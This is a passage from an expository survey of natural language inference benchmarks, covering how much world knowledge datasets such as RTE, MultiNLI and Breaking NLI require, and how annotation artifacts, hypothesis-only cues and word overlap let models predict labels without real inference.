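LoBue and Yates (2011) give the most detailed count, in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*. They started with 600 pairs from the fifth challenge and dropped those labelled "unknown", then those that depended mostly or entirely on grammar, coreference, synonyms or more general words for the same thing. This left 108 pairs, or 18% of the 600. If the fifth challenge had the same mix of labels as the fourth, in which 35% of pairs were unknown, the 108 make up about 28% of the entailments and contradictions.

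The 18% is probably an underestimate for the whole set, since readers need knowledge to see that some conclusions do not follow. For example, a reader who thought that only scouts stay at scout camps would get the Iowa tornado pair wrong.

For each of the 108 pairs, one of the two researchers wrote out the steps from the text to the label. This work took more than three months in total. In one pair, the text reports that Nadya Suleman has four of her octuplets at home, "along with her six other children", and the hypothesis is that she has 14 children. The reader has to know that octuplets are eight children and then add eight and six. The steps for all the pairs contained 221 statements of world knowledge, about two per pair.

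Five undergraduates then sorted the statements into 20 categories. Their agreement was fairly good, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.678. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) These were the most common categories, averaged over the five students:

| Category | Share of statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 16.5% | Sydney is in Australia |
| Functionality | 8.7% | A person has only one father |
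| Definitions | 7.8% | A "seat" is an object that holds one person |
| Preconditions | 7.1% | A naturalised citizen of a place was not born there |
| Support and opposition | 6.6% | Someone who founds a thing supports it |
| Arithmetic | 6.1% | 115 passengers and 6 crew make 121 people |
| Membership | 5.2% | A minister is part of the government |
| Cause and effect | 4.9% | Someone welcomed into an organisation belongs to it |

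The share for geography is a little high, because LoBue and Yates told the students to choose it even when a statement also fitted another category, such as "part of". Even so, nothing in the table requires a domain theory, meaning a connected set of principles like those needed to work out whether a reaction mixture gets hot. Preconditions and causes come closest, but the examples are single rules that a program could store one at a time.

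One of the smaller categories, "omniscience" (3.3% of the statements), is the assumption that a text leaves out nothing relevant. For example, one text reports that Fitzpatrick pleaded guilty to fraud and making a false report, and the hypothesis that he is accused of robbery is labeled a contradiction. That label is correct only if the text lists every charge against him. Neutral seems the better label, since people can face several charges at once.

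### SICK and MultiNLI

Some datasets avoid world knowledge on purpose, including SICK, the small dataset on which Bowman and colleagues tried out their network. In *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models*, Beltagy, Cheng and colleagues (2015) chose SICK to test their own system because the dataset's designers had focused on lexical knowledge rather than world knowledge. A high score on SICK is therefore no evidence that a program can reason with facts about the world.

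MultiNLI has no such restriction. *TaxiNLI* (Joshi, Aditya and colleagues, 2020) measured how often MultiNLI pairs depend on world knowledge. Two trained annotators went through 10,071 pairs, spread evenly over the labels and genres, and marked which of 15 kinds of reasoning each pair needs. Two of the 15 are kinds of knowledge. "World" covers named people and places, history, current events and specialist fields. "Taxonomic" covers hierarchies, such as a piano being a musical instrument.

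K, Sathe and colleagues (2021) report the counts, with some categories merged, in *Analyzing the Effects of Reasoning Types on Cross-Lingual Transfer Performance*. Only 602 pairs, or 6%, needed either kind of knowledge, compared with 2,724 for word substitutions and 2,877 for syntax. Just 19 pairs were marked as taxonomic.

If the 6% figure is right, world knowledge can make very little difference to a MultiNLI score. A model that got all the pairs that need it wrong and all the others right would still score 94%. RoBERTa, the best model that Joshi and colleagues tested, scored 92.3% on the matched set. They report that RoBERTa and a similar model, BERT, both leading models in 2020, did well on linguistic reasoning but quite poorly on pairs that need world knowledge.

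The 6% is a rough figure, though. The average kappa on the 600 pairs that both annotators marked was only 0.226, although Joshi and colleagues call the agreement reasonable, and "world" was among the categories with the weakest agreement. K and colleagues found similar disagreement when native speakers marked translated pairs. For "I'm from New York" and "I'm from Texas", the English annotator used world knowledge, while the Swahili annotator reasoned about the distance between the two places and marked the pair as spatial.

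The definition of "world" also leaves out many everyday expectations. Joshi and colleagues put causal reasoning in a separate category of 2,353 pairs, many of which are neutral pairs whose hypothesis adds a motive that the premise does not mention. Deciding that a motive is plausible but unproven takes some knowledge of people. Yet one pair marked "world" requires only recognising "ED" as short for "emergency department".

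K and colleagues also marked 1,435 pairs from XNLI, a related dataset in 15 languages, and found that 154 (11%) needed knowledge. The true share for MultiNLI could easily be that high, or higher under a broader definition of knowledge. But it would have to be several times higher for knowledge to affect the score as much as word meaning and syntax do.

### The GLUE diagnostic set

Few ordinary pairs need world knowledge, so one solution is to write pairs that do. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) did this on a small scale in *GLUE*, with a diagnostic set intended for analysing errors rather than ranking models. This set is separate from GLUE's main test, which combines nine language tasks, including MultiNLI and a merged version of the RTE sets.

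They first listed what a model should be able to handle, in four groups: word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge. The knowledge group is divided into common sense and world knowledge, and includes the exothermic reaction pair. For each item, they looked for a real sentence in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia or academic papers that they could easily adapt to test it. They edited the sentence as little as possible to make a pair, so that the two sentences shared most of their words and structure. They then labelled the pair twice, with each sentence in turn as the premise. This produced about 1,100 labelled examples, or 1,104 according to a survey of such sets by AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025).

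The labels are unevenly distributed, so Wang and colleagues scored models with a correlation coefficient instead of accuracy. Multiplied by 100, the coefficient is 100 for perfect answers and about 0 for uninformed guessing. Six language researchers who labelled a sample of the pairs averaged 80.

The models of 2018 did far worse. The model with the best overall diagnostic score, 28, scored only 14 on the knowledge group, although its accuracy on MultiNLI was about 77%. Scores on the knowledge group ranged from 9 to 27 across all the models. The model that scored 27 had a MultiNLI accuracy of only about 65%, so higher accuracy on MultiNLI did not mean a higher knowledge score.

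The results show that a model could get three-quarters of MultiNLI right while its answers on the knowledge pairs were only slightly better than guesses, although a correlation of 14 is not directly comparable with an accuracy of 77%. Knowledge was not necessarily the models' special weakness, since they also scored poorly on the other three groups, and Wang and colleagues warn against comparing scores between groups.

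### The puzzle of KIM

Early RTE programs relied heavily on resources such as WordNet, which records relations between words as well as their definitions. Neural networks trained on SNLI mostly used word embeddings instead. These are lists of numbers that represent each word according to the contexts in which it appears.

The Knowledge-based Inference Model (KIM), which Chen and colleagues published in 2018, extended ESIM, a network that matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis. KIM also received the WordNet relation between the matched words, for example that they are opposites or that one is a kind of the other. It gained only 0.6 percentage points over ESIM on the SNLI test set, or about 60 of nearly 10,000 pairs, even though these relations should help with a task that depends so much on word meaning.

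Glockner and colleagues offered two possible explanations, that KIM used the knowledge poorly or that the SNLI test hardly required it. There may also have been little room for improvement, since KIM scored 88.6% and they put human performance on SNLI at 87.7%. Many of the remaining errors could therefore have been on pairs with doubtful labels.

### Breaking NLI: changing one word

To distinguish between these explanations, Glockner and colleagues built Breaking NLI, a set of 8,193 pairs that depend almost entirely on word knowledge. They took premises from SNLI's training data and made each hypothesis by replacing one word, or a short phrase such as "electric guitar". A synonym or a more general word usually gives an entailment, while an opposite or a different member of the same category gives a contradiction. For example, replacing "electric guitar" with "saxophone" gives a contradiction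 because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event.

Every replacement word already occurred in SNLI's training data, so a model could not fail because a word was new to it. The program that generated the pairs also discarded unlikely word combinations, such as the result of replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. Three crowd workers checked each pair. The set is easier for people than SNLI, with estimated human performance of 94.1%.

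Glockner and colleagues tested three networks without WordNet (Decomposable Attention, Residual-Stacked-Encoder and ESIM), as well as KIM. They also wrote a simple program that looks up the relation between the original word and its replacement in WordNet and chooses the label by fixed rules. These scores, too, are history, and matter now for what they reveal about SNLI:

| Model | Training data | SNLI test set | Breaking NLI |
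|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI and MultiNLI | 84.9% | 65.8% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | SNLI | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | SNLI and MultiNLI | 84.6% | 68.2% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| ESIM | SNLI and MultiNLI | 86.3% | 74.9% |
| KIM | SNLI | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet lookup | None | Not tested | 85.8% |

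KIM beat ESIM by about 18 points on the new set but by less than one point on SNLI. So KIM could use WordNet relations when they were needed, but the SNLI test examples seldom required them.

The absolute scores need careful interpretation because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any model in the table. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and advise using the set only alongside SNLI. The imbalance does not explain the networks' low scores, since a bias towards "contradiction" would have raised them.

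The results by category show where the networks went wrong:

| Category | Example | Pairs | ESIM | KIM | WordNet lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | loves, dislikes | 1,147 | 70.4% | 86.5% | 95.5% |
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 894 | 99.7% | 92.1% | 70.5% |
| Cardinal numbers | five, seven | 759 | 75.5% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| Nationalities | Greek, Italian | 755 | 35.9% | 73.5% | 78.5% |
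| Drinks | lemonade, beer | 731 | 63.7% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Antonyms from WordNet | sitting, standing | 706 | 74.6% | 78.8% | 94.5% |
| Colours | red, blue | 699 | 96.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Ordinal numbers | fifth, 16th | 663 | 21.0% | 56.6% | 40.7% |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 613 | 25.4% | 70.8% | 100.0% |
| Rooms | kitchen, bathroom | 595 | 69.4% | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| Materials | stone, glass | 397 | 89.7% | 98.7% | 75.3% |
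| Vegetables | tomato, potato | 109 | 31.2% | 79.8% | 86.2% |
| Instruments | harmonica, harp | 65 | 90.8% | 96.9% | 67.7% |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 60 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 100.0% |

ESIM did well on colours, which are common in photo captions, and very badly on planets, which are rare in them. It scored nearly perfectly on synonyms, but probably without recognising them. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the networks answered "entailment" because the two sentences shared almost all their words. That answer is right for synonyms but wrong for nearly everything else in the set.

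Embeddings make some of these contradictions harder to spot. A man in Mexico is not in Peru, but "Mexico" and "Peru" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are similar. Decomposable Attention, which keeps its embeddings fixed during training, got 46.2% of the contradictions right when the two words' embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.6, and 20.2% when the similarity was 0.9 to 1.

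KIM did not always use its knowledge well. It got only 5% of the planet pairs right, while the simple lookup program got all of them right, so the relations were in WordNet. On countries, KIM scored 29 points lower than the lookup program. The first explanation of the puzzle is therefore partly true, but it cannot account for the large gain on the whole set.

### Learned from the training data, or never needed

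That SNLI's test set rarely rewards WordNet relations does not mean that its pairs need no word knowledge. A network could have learned the necessary relations from SNLI's own training data. Glockner and colleagues checked how ESIM's accuracy on a pair of words varied with the number of training contradictions that had the first word in the premise and the second in the hypothesis:

| Training contradictions with the two words | ESIM's accuracy |
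|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

ESIM could evidently learn that red is not blue, but it needed several examples for each pair of words. SNLI's test captions come from the same source as its training captions, so many of the same word pairs probably recur. KIM's gain on SNLI may have been small because of this repetition or because many sentence pairs needed no word knowledge, and Breaking NLI does not show how much each contributed. Either way, a high SNLI score was not evidence that a model had learned about words beyond those it was trained on.

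The experiment leaves the larger question about world knowledge open. Its categories include countries and planets, but the only fact a program needs about Mars and Venus is that they are different planets. Because each hypothesis differs from its premise by one word or phrase, the background knowledge needed is nearly always a relation between two expressions, which is why a program that only consults WordNet can do so well. A program could not infer from such relations that a strongly exothermic reaction in a well-cooled reactor may leave the mixture cool, so a model could get all 8,193 pairs right and still be unable to apply a domain theory.

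## Predicting the label from the hypothesis alone

The hypothesis alone should not be enough to predict the label, since a sentence like "Nobody is in the pool" follows from some premises and contradicts others. But the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI made up each sentence to fit a given label, and they developed habits in their wording. These habits produced annotation artifacts, which are features of the wording that predict the label only because of how people wrote or labelled the data. The usual test for them is a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that gets the hypothesis but not the premise. If it does much better than always giving the most common label, the hypotheses contain cues to the label.

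### How writing to order leaves cues

A worker who has to write three sentences quickly needs a routine that works for almost any caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, illustrate the common routines with one SNLI caption, about a woman on a loading dock who is talking to two men and selling bamboo sticks:

- Entailment: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." A vaguer statement is a safe way to write a true one. Workers turned dogs into animals, guitars into instruments and exact numbers into "some" or "at least".
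- Neutral: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The worker adds a detail that the caption cannot confirm, such as a purpose or a feeling.
- Contradiction: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The worker negates something, or gives people an activity that excludes the one in the caption. Sleeping excludes nearly all of them.

SNLI's instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their sample captions included animals "outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". The word "cat" is also a cue for contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs' captions describe dogs.

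Some phrases settle the label almost completely. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted two-word phrases in SNLI's training hypotheses:

| Phrase | Occurrences | Usual label | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 1,784 | Contradiction | 100% |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | Contradiction | 86% |
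| a cat | 1,718 | Contradiction | 85% |
| a human | 1,236 | Entailment | 93% |
| is outdoors | 1,554 | Entailment | 88% |
| tall human | 587 | Neutral | 100% |
| waiting for | 2,994 | Neutral | 75% |

"Tall human" is such an odd phrase that a few workers probably reused it as a formula.

Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of SNLI's hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Adding a detail to make a hypothesis neutral also makes it longer. Some workers made entailments just by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

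### Finding the words that predict a label

To find the strongest cues, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the word and the label occur together, and the bottom is how often they would if they were unrelated. PMI is therefore 0 for a word that is equally common under every label, positive for a word that is more common under the given label than overall, and negative for one that is less common.

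Take an invented dataset of 300,000 hypotheses, with the number that contain each word:

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 10 | 10 | 980 | 1,000 |
| outdoors | 1,600 | 250 | 150 | 2,000 |
| man | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| accordionist | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All hypotheses | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |

For "nobody" and contradiction, the numerator is 980/300,000, or 0.00327, and the denominator is 1,000/300,000 × 1/3, or 0.00111. The ratio is 2.94, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is 1.08. "Outdoors" has a PMI of 0.88 with entailment, and "man" has a PMI of 0 with every label.

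"Accordionist" appears in only three sentences, but it scores 1.10 with contradiction, the highest possible value when the three labels are equally common. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the count for every word-label pair to stop rare words from filling the list. In the invented table, this lowers the score for "accordionist" to 0.02, while "nobody" still scores 0.91 and "outdoors" 0.80.

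Even the strongest cues are fairly rare. None of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions or 7.6% of MultiNLI's, so a classifier has to combine many cues to do well.

### A classifier that never receives the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. FastText uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words in a sentence.

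| Test set | fastText, hypothesis only | Majority-class baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 52.3% | 35.2% |

Some of the correct answers behind the 67% are lucky guesses, so cues reveal less than two-thirds of the labels. If a program could identify the label from some hypotheses and guessed at random on the rest, it would need to identify about half of SNLI's labels to score 67%, and about 30% of MultiNLI's to score 53%. Those are still large shares for a test that is supposed to measure the relation between two sentences.

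Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into easy items, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and hard items, which it had mislabelled. They trained three of the leading networks of the time, Decomposable Attention, ESIM and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), on the ordinary training data, with both sentences, and scored them on each part. The Breaking NLI experiment also includes the first two networks.

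| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

All three models scored over 20 points lower on the hard items, and the gaps were about as large on the mismatched set. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on artifacts and that earlier scores had overestimated their ability.

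The second conclusion is safer than the first. Items with a cue may also be easier for a model that uses both sentences properly. If the caption describes a boy in a pool, "Nobody is in a pool" is a very simple contradiction. The hard items also probably include a disproportionate number of doubtful labels, because a mislabelled item is more likely to go against the usual cues. The models still scored far above chance on the hard items, so they must have used the premise at least some of the time.

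Removing the easy items would not fix the data. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if we remove every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mainly in entailments and neutral pairs and becomes a cue for those labels instead. Models can also learn true facts from many of the easy items, such as that a dog is an animal. The individual items are correct, but the cues are unevenly distributed across the labels, so Gururangan and colleagues recommend balancing them.

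### The same test on ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on more datasets, using a neural network instead of fastText. Their MultiNLI scores are for the MultiNLI development sets.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
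| MultiNLI, matched | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.2% | 35.2% |
| SciTail | Answers to science questions, as statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Programs generated them, people rated their likelihood | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
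| ADD-1 | The premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SPR | Templates about the participants in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | The premise with one word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | The premise with a noun in place of a pronoun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The network beat the majority class on six of the ten datasets. It led by about 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote on request, but also by about 21 points on SPR. The cues outside SNLI and MultiNLI have different causes.

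In FN+, the cue is bad grammar. A program made the false hypotheses by swapping words, which produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Among those the network labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of those not entailed.

In SPR, the cue is a fact about the world. Its hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and a reader can tell which is true without a premise. The network scored 86.6%, while the best published system that used both sentences scored 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues are reluctant to call this a flaw of the same kind, since knowing that experts are sentient is part of understanding language. But these pairs break the rule that background knowledge alone must not be enough, so they can't test whether a program draws conclusions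 from a text.

DPR shows that a low hypothesis-only score can also be misleading. One of its hypotheses is "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", which most readers would reject without any premise. The network tested in 2018 did no better than chance, but a model trained on more information about dogs and thieves might. A score at the majority baseline shows only that one particular classifier could not extract a useful signal from the hypotheses.

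### An available cue and a used one

A high hypothesis-only score has a similar limit. It shows that the hypotheses contain a cue a model can learn, but a model trained on both sentences may not rely on that cue, because it can also use the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by editing premises. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, where it scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. Then they picked 300 test items that were likely to contain cues, kept each hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a lush green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would still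 predict the original label.

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

RoBERTa's average accuracy is 73%, while a simple model that used only words and short phrases from both sentences scored 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that RoBERTa had learned to use the premise despite the artifacts, which is right for most of these items. But they also describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, and the 42% for hypotheses that workers wrote as neutral is an exception. These hypotheses tend to have an added detail, and RoBERTa usually failed to answer "entailment" even when the new premise confirmed that detail.

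Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran a larger and cruder test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They took every item that a model had labelled as an entailment or a contradiction and replaced its premise with one from another item chosen at random. The hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" might then be paired with the premise "The dog barked", and the right answer becomes neutral (or "not entailed" in RTE). They measure attentiveness as the share of the model's answers that change.

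They fine-tuned 12 models on each dataset. Attentiveness was 97% to 100% on RTE but only 47% to 82% on MultiNLI, whose hypotheses contain much stronger cues. Strong cues did not always lower attentiveness. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, models that never saw a question with its correct passage could exploit strong patterns in one part of the input, yet models trained on the full input scored about 98% or more for attentiveness.

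The smaller version of RoBERTa scored 73% for attentiveness on MultiNLI, almost the same as its average on Srikanth and Rudinger's edited items. One team found its result encouraging, while the other found its result discouraging. Although the datasets and tests differ, both results are consistent with a model that usually uses the premise but relies on the hypothesis alone in a substantial minority of cases.

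Elazar and colleagues also prompted GPT-3, an early large language model, without fine-tuning it. Adding nine solved examples to the prompt raised its accuracy on MultiNLI but lowered its attentiveness from 93% to 62%. They suspect that GPT-3 had memorised part of the benchmark, which might explain the 62% but does not by itself explain why attentiveness was so much higher with no examples.

Pairing a hypothesis with a random premise does not work as a test for every dataset. On SNLI, the new pair was neutral only 70% of the time, because many captions mention a man or a woman, and the dataset's convention is to treat a man or woman mentioned in both sentences as the same person. Elazar and colleagues therefore left SNLI out.

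### Hypotheses written by language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found that the habits are worse in text from large language models, which researchers now often use in place of crowd workers. They gave SNLI's instructions, almost unchanged, and a third of its training premises to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, all released in 2023. Each model produced 133,629 training pairs. Proebsting and Poliak then trained hypothesis-only versions of BERT, which scored between 86% and 96% on the new datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written one.

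The models' hypotheses were far more repetitive than the workers'. About a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming, nearly always in a pool. The capitalised word "There" occurs over 16,000 times in Mistral's hypotheses, 99% of them in entailments. A classifier limited to ten words scored over 60% on each of the three datasets, but barely beat the majority class on SNLI.

Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's. Checking labels one at a time cannot reveal that they are predictable from the hypothesis alone, since "Two women are swimming in a pool" does contradict a caption about a hike. GPT-4's hypotheses also had similar patterns to the workers'. BERT trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on SNLI itself.

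This was raw output from one prompt, and the models wrote about each caption separately, so they had no way to avoid repeating a sentence. More careful methods seem to help. Elazar and colleagues' hypothesis-only models beat the majority baseline by only 7 points on WANLI, a dataset that workers and a language model made together.

*SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a test about Southeast Asian cultures, reports an even lower result. Two versions of Google's Gemma model scored 77 to 88 with both sentences and 21 to 29 with the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3 for random guessing. These are F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the items with a given label and rarely applies that label to other items. If F1 is averaged over three equally common labels, a model that always answers "neutral" scores about 17. "Neutral" is a sensible answer when the premise is missing, so the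 low scores may reflect frequent "neutral" answers more than an absence of cues in the hypotheses. A classifier trained on thousands of the dataset's own hypotheses gives stronger evidence, because it has had a chance to learn their patterns.

### "Not enough information" in fact checking

Fact-checking datasets have the same structure as NLI datasets. The claim is the hypothesis, the evidence is the premise, and "not enough information" (NEI) corresponds to neutral. For NEI examples, the dataset builders have to find or make evidence that doesn't settle the claim, and how they do this can leave a cue to the label in the evidence.

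Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, made several versions of SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, that differed only in the evidence paired with the NEI items. One version used a fixed marker for missing evidence, and another used a passage on an unrelated subject. Two harder versions used relevant text that did not settle the claim: closely related search engine results in one, and sentences from a cited document, excluding those that decide the claim, in the other.

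DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on NEI items when it trained and was tested on the marker. On both harder versions it scored 0.000. It did so in all five training runs, and so did two similar models. Qiu and colleagues also tested how many of 54 hard items, all checked by people, each version of DeBERTa recognised as NEI:

| Evidence for NEI items in training | Share of hard items recognised |
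|---|---|
| Fixed marker | 0% |
| Unrelated passages | 21.6% |
| Sentences from cited documents | 67.9% |
| Search-engine near misses | 69.1% |
| Balanced mixture of all types | 91.5% |

After training on the marker, DeBERTa labelled most of the hard items as supported claims, and did so with high confidence, which is the worst kind of mistake for a fact checker.

A larger language model, Qwen2.5-7B, recognised 96% of the hard items with no fine-tuning, partly because it overused the NEI label. It recognised 1% after fine-tuning on the marker and 86% after fine-tuning on the balanced mixture. A shortcut in the training data can therefore remove an ability a model already had. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 54 items, all from one field, but the drop to 1% is much too large to be chance.

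The reaction in the well-cooled reactor is a hard item in this sense. The premise is about the same reaction as the hypothesis and the relevant kind of property, but it does not determine the temperature. A model that has learned to answer "neutral" only when the subject changes would get it wrong.

### Training against the cues

Since cues are hard to keep out of the data, researchers might instead train models to ignore them. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts* proposed a way to do this for DIIN in 2019, without extra data, and evaluated it on other datasets. That was sensible, because a model can use the cues to score well on a test set from the same source as its training data.

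One approach gives less weight to training examples that a hypothesis-only model finds obvious. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, weights each example by

w = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε),

where c is the hypothesis-only model's confidence in its answer and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An example with a confidence of 0.4 gets a weight of about 3.95, and one with a confidence of 0.9 gets about 1.17. The uncertain example therefore counts more than three times as much.

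On SNLI, this lowered accuracy only from 89.3% to 89.1%. The share of answers that matched the hypothesis-only model's fell from 49.85% to 45%, which Mathew takes as a drop in reliance on cues. This is weak evidence, because a perfect model would match the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right, so less agreement is not always better. Mathew also gives two figures for the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, 57.7% and 45.8%, so it is unclear how much agreement to expect.

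Another approach adds training examples in which the cue suggests the wrong label. Elazar and colleagues added MultiNLI hypotheses with random premises, labelled neutral, to the training data of T5-large, a Google language model. Its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. But the attentiveness test uses the same kind of examples as the added training data. Qiu and colleagues' result for unrelated passages suggests that the model may have learned mainly to detect a change of subject.

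Román Jaimes used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to make closer edits. It rewrote the premises of items that contained the strongest cue phrases, changing as little as possible, so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. The pipeline kept an edit only if two language models approved it. In the finished set, exactly half of the items with "nobody is" are labeled contradiction.

The main measure was consistency, the share of pairs (an original item and its edited version) in which a model labels both items correctly. A hypothesis-only model must score 0%, because it gives the same answer to both items. ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, scored 63.5% after ordinary training on SNLI, and 81.0% after further training on an equal mixture of ordinary SNLI items and the new set. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell by only one point, to 88.4%. When Román Jaimes left the ordinary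 items out of the mixture, accuracy on them fell by more than five points.

This is better evidence than a drop in agreement, since the model had to follow the premise to get both labels right. But the same process produced the training and test edits, around many of the same phrases, so the gain may not carry over to other cues. The edited examples also require little world knowledge. One edit moves the boys' trampoline inside, which contradicts "The boys are outside".

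## Predicting the label from word overlap

A program that gets both sentences can still choose a label without working out what either one means. It can simply check how many of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, define lexical overlap as

overlap = |h ∩ p| / |h|,

where the top of the fraction is the number of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, and the bottom is the total number of words in the hypothesis. Overlap is 0 if the sentences share no words and 1 if every word of the hypothesis is in the premise.

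In one RTE-5 pair from Clark's note, labeled entailment, the premise contains the sentence "Doña Porcela is a respected traditional healer here", and the hypothesis is "Doña Porcela is a healer". All five words of the hypothesis are in the premise, so the overlap is 5/5, or 1.

The other premise reports that a space capsule has docked with three people aboard: "a Russian cosmonaut, an American astronaut and U.S. billionaire tourist Charles Simonyi". The hypothesis is "Charles Simonyi is a Russian cosmonaut". Five of its six words, all but "is", occur in the premise, so the overlap is 0.83. Clark calls the overlap perfect, which is right if we ignore very common words. But the hypothesis is false, and Clark's program BLUE accepted it.

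To reject the hypothesis, a reader has to see that the premise lists three different people. Punctuation alone doesn't show this, since "Einstein, an Austrian citizen and brilliant scientist" has a similar form and describes one man. Clark notes that it helps to know that Russians are not usually Americans and that astronauts are not usually tourists.

A program could require a higher overlap before it accepts a hypothesis, but no threshold sorts these pairs correctly:

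| Hypothesis | Overlap | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Doña Porcela is a healer. | 5/5 | Yes |
| A roaming text cost 46 euro cents. | 7/7 | No |
| Charles Simonyi is a Russian cosmonaut. | 5/6 | No |
| Ian Tomlinson was a newspaper vendor. | 3/6 | Yes |
| Red River will overflow its banks. | 3/6 | Yes |
| The reaction media got very hot. | 2/6 | Yes |

In the roaming pair, the 46-cent price cap applies to a minute of a voice call, not to a text. The last three hypotheses follow only with background knowledge, and they have the lowest overlap in the table. Any overlap threshold low enough to accept them also accepts the two false hypotheses.

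### Why the cue works on ordinary data

Crowd workers tend to write an entailed hypothesis by cutting words from the premise and a neutral one by adding a detail, which also makes overlap a cue to the label. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that MultiNLI's workers reused the premise's words to save effort.

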